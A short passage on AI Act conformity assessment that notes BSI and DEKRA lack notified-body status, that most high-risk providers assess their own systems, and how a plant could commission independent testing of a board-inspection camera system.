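BSI is not yet a "notified body", an organisation officially authorised to assess systems under the Act. Its German competitor DEKRA gained accreditation for biometric systems in March, but had not announced notified-body status either. Most providers of other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses assess their own, so a critical-infrastructure system can comply with the law without any outsider ever having seen it.

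None of the three schemes would establish the board system's detection rate. The risk-management scheme could show that the supplier has a sound process for finding and controlling risks, and the language-model scheme might suit the plant's maintenance assistant. For the camera system, the plant could hire an independent laboratory to choose the test boards, run the acceptance test and report the results for each subgroup. The report would add evidence to the first row of the plant's assurance case, provided it states the model version, the operating conditions and the number of defective boards. If the plant can't get the raw results, it should at least ask which requirements the assessor tested and who supplied the boards, because a supplier that chose its own could earn a certificate without showing much about how the system performs in the plant's production.
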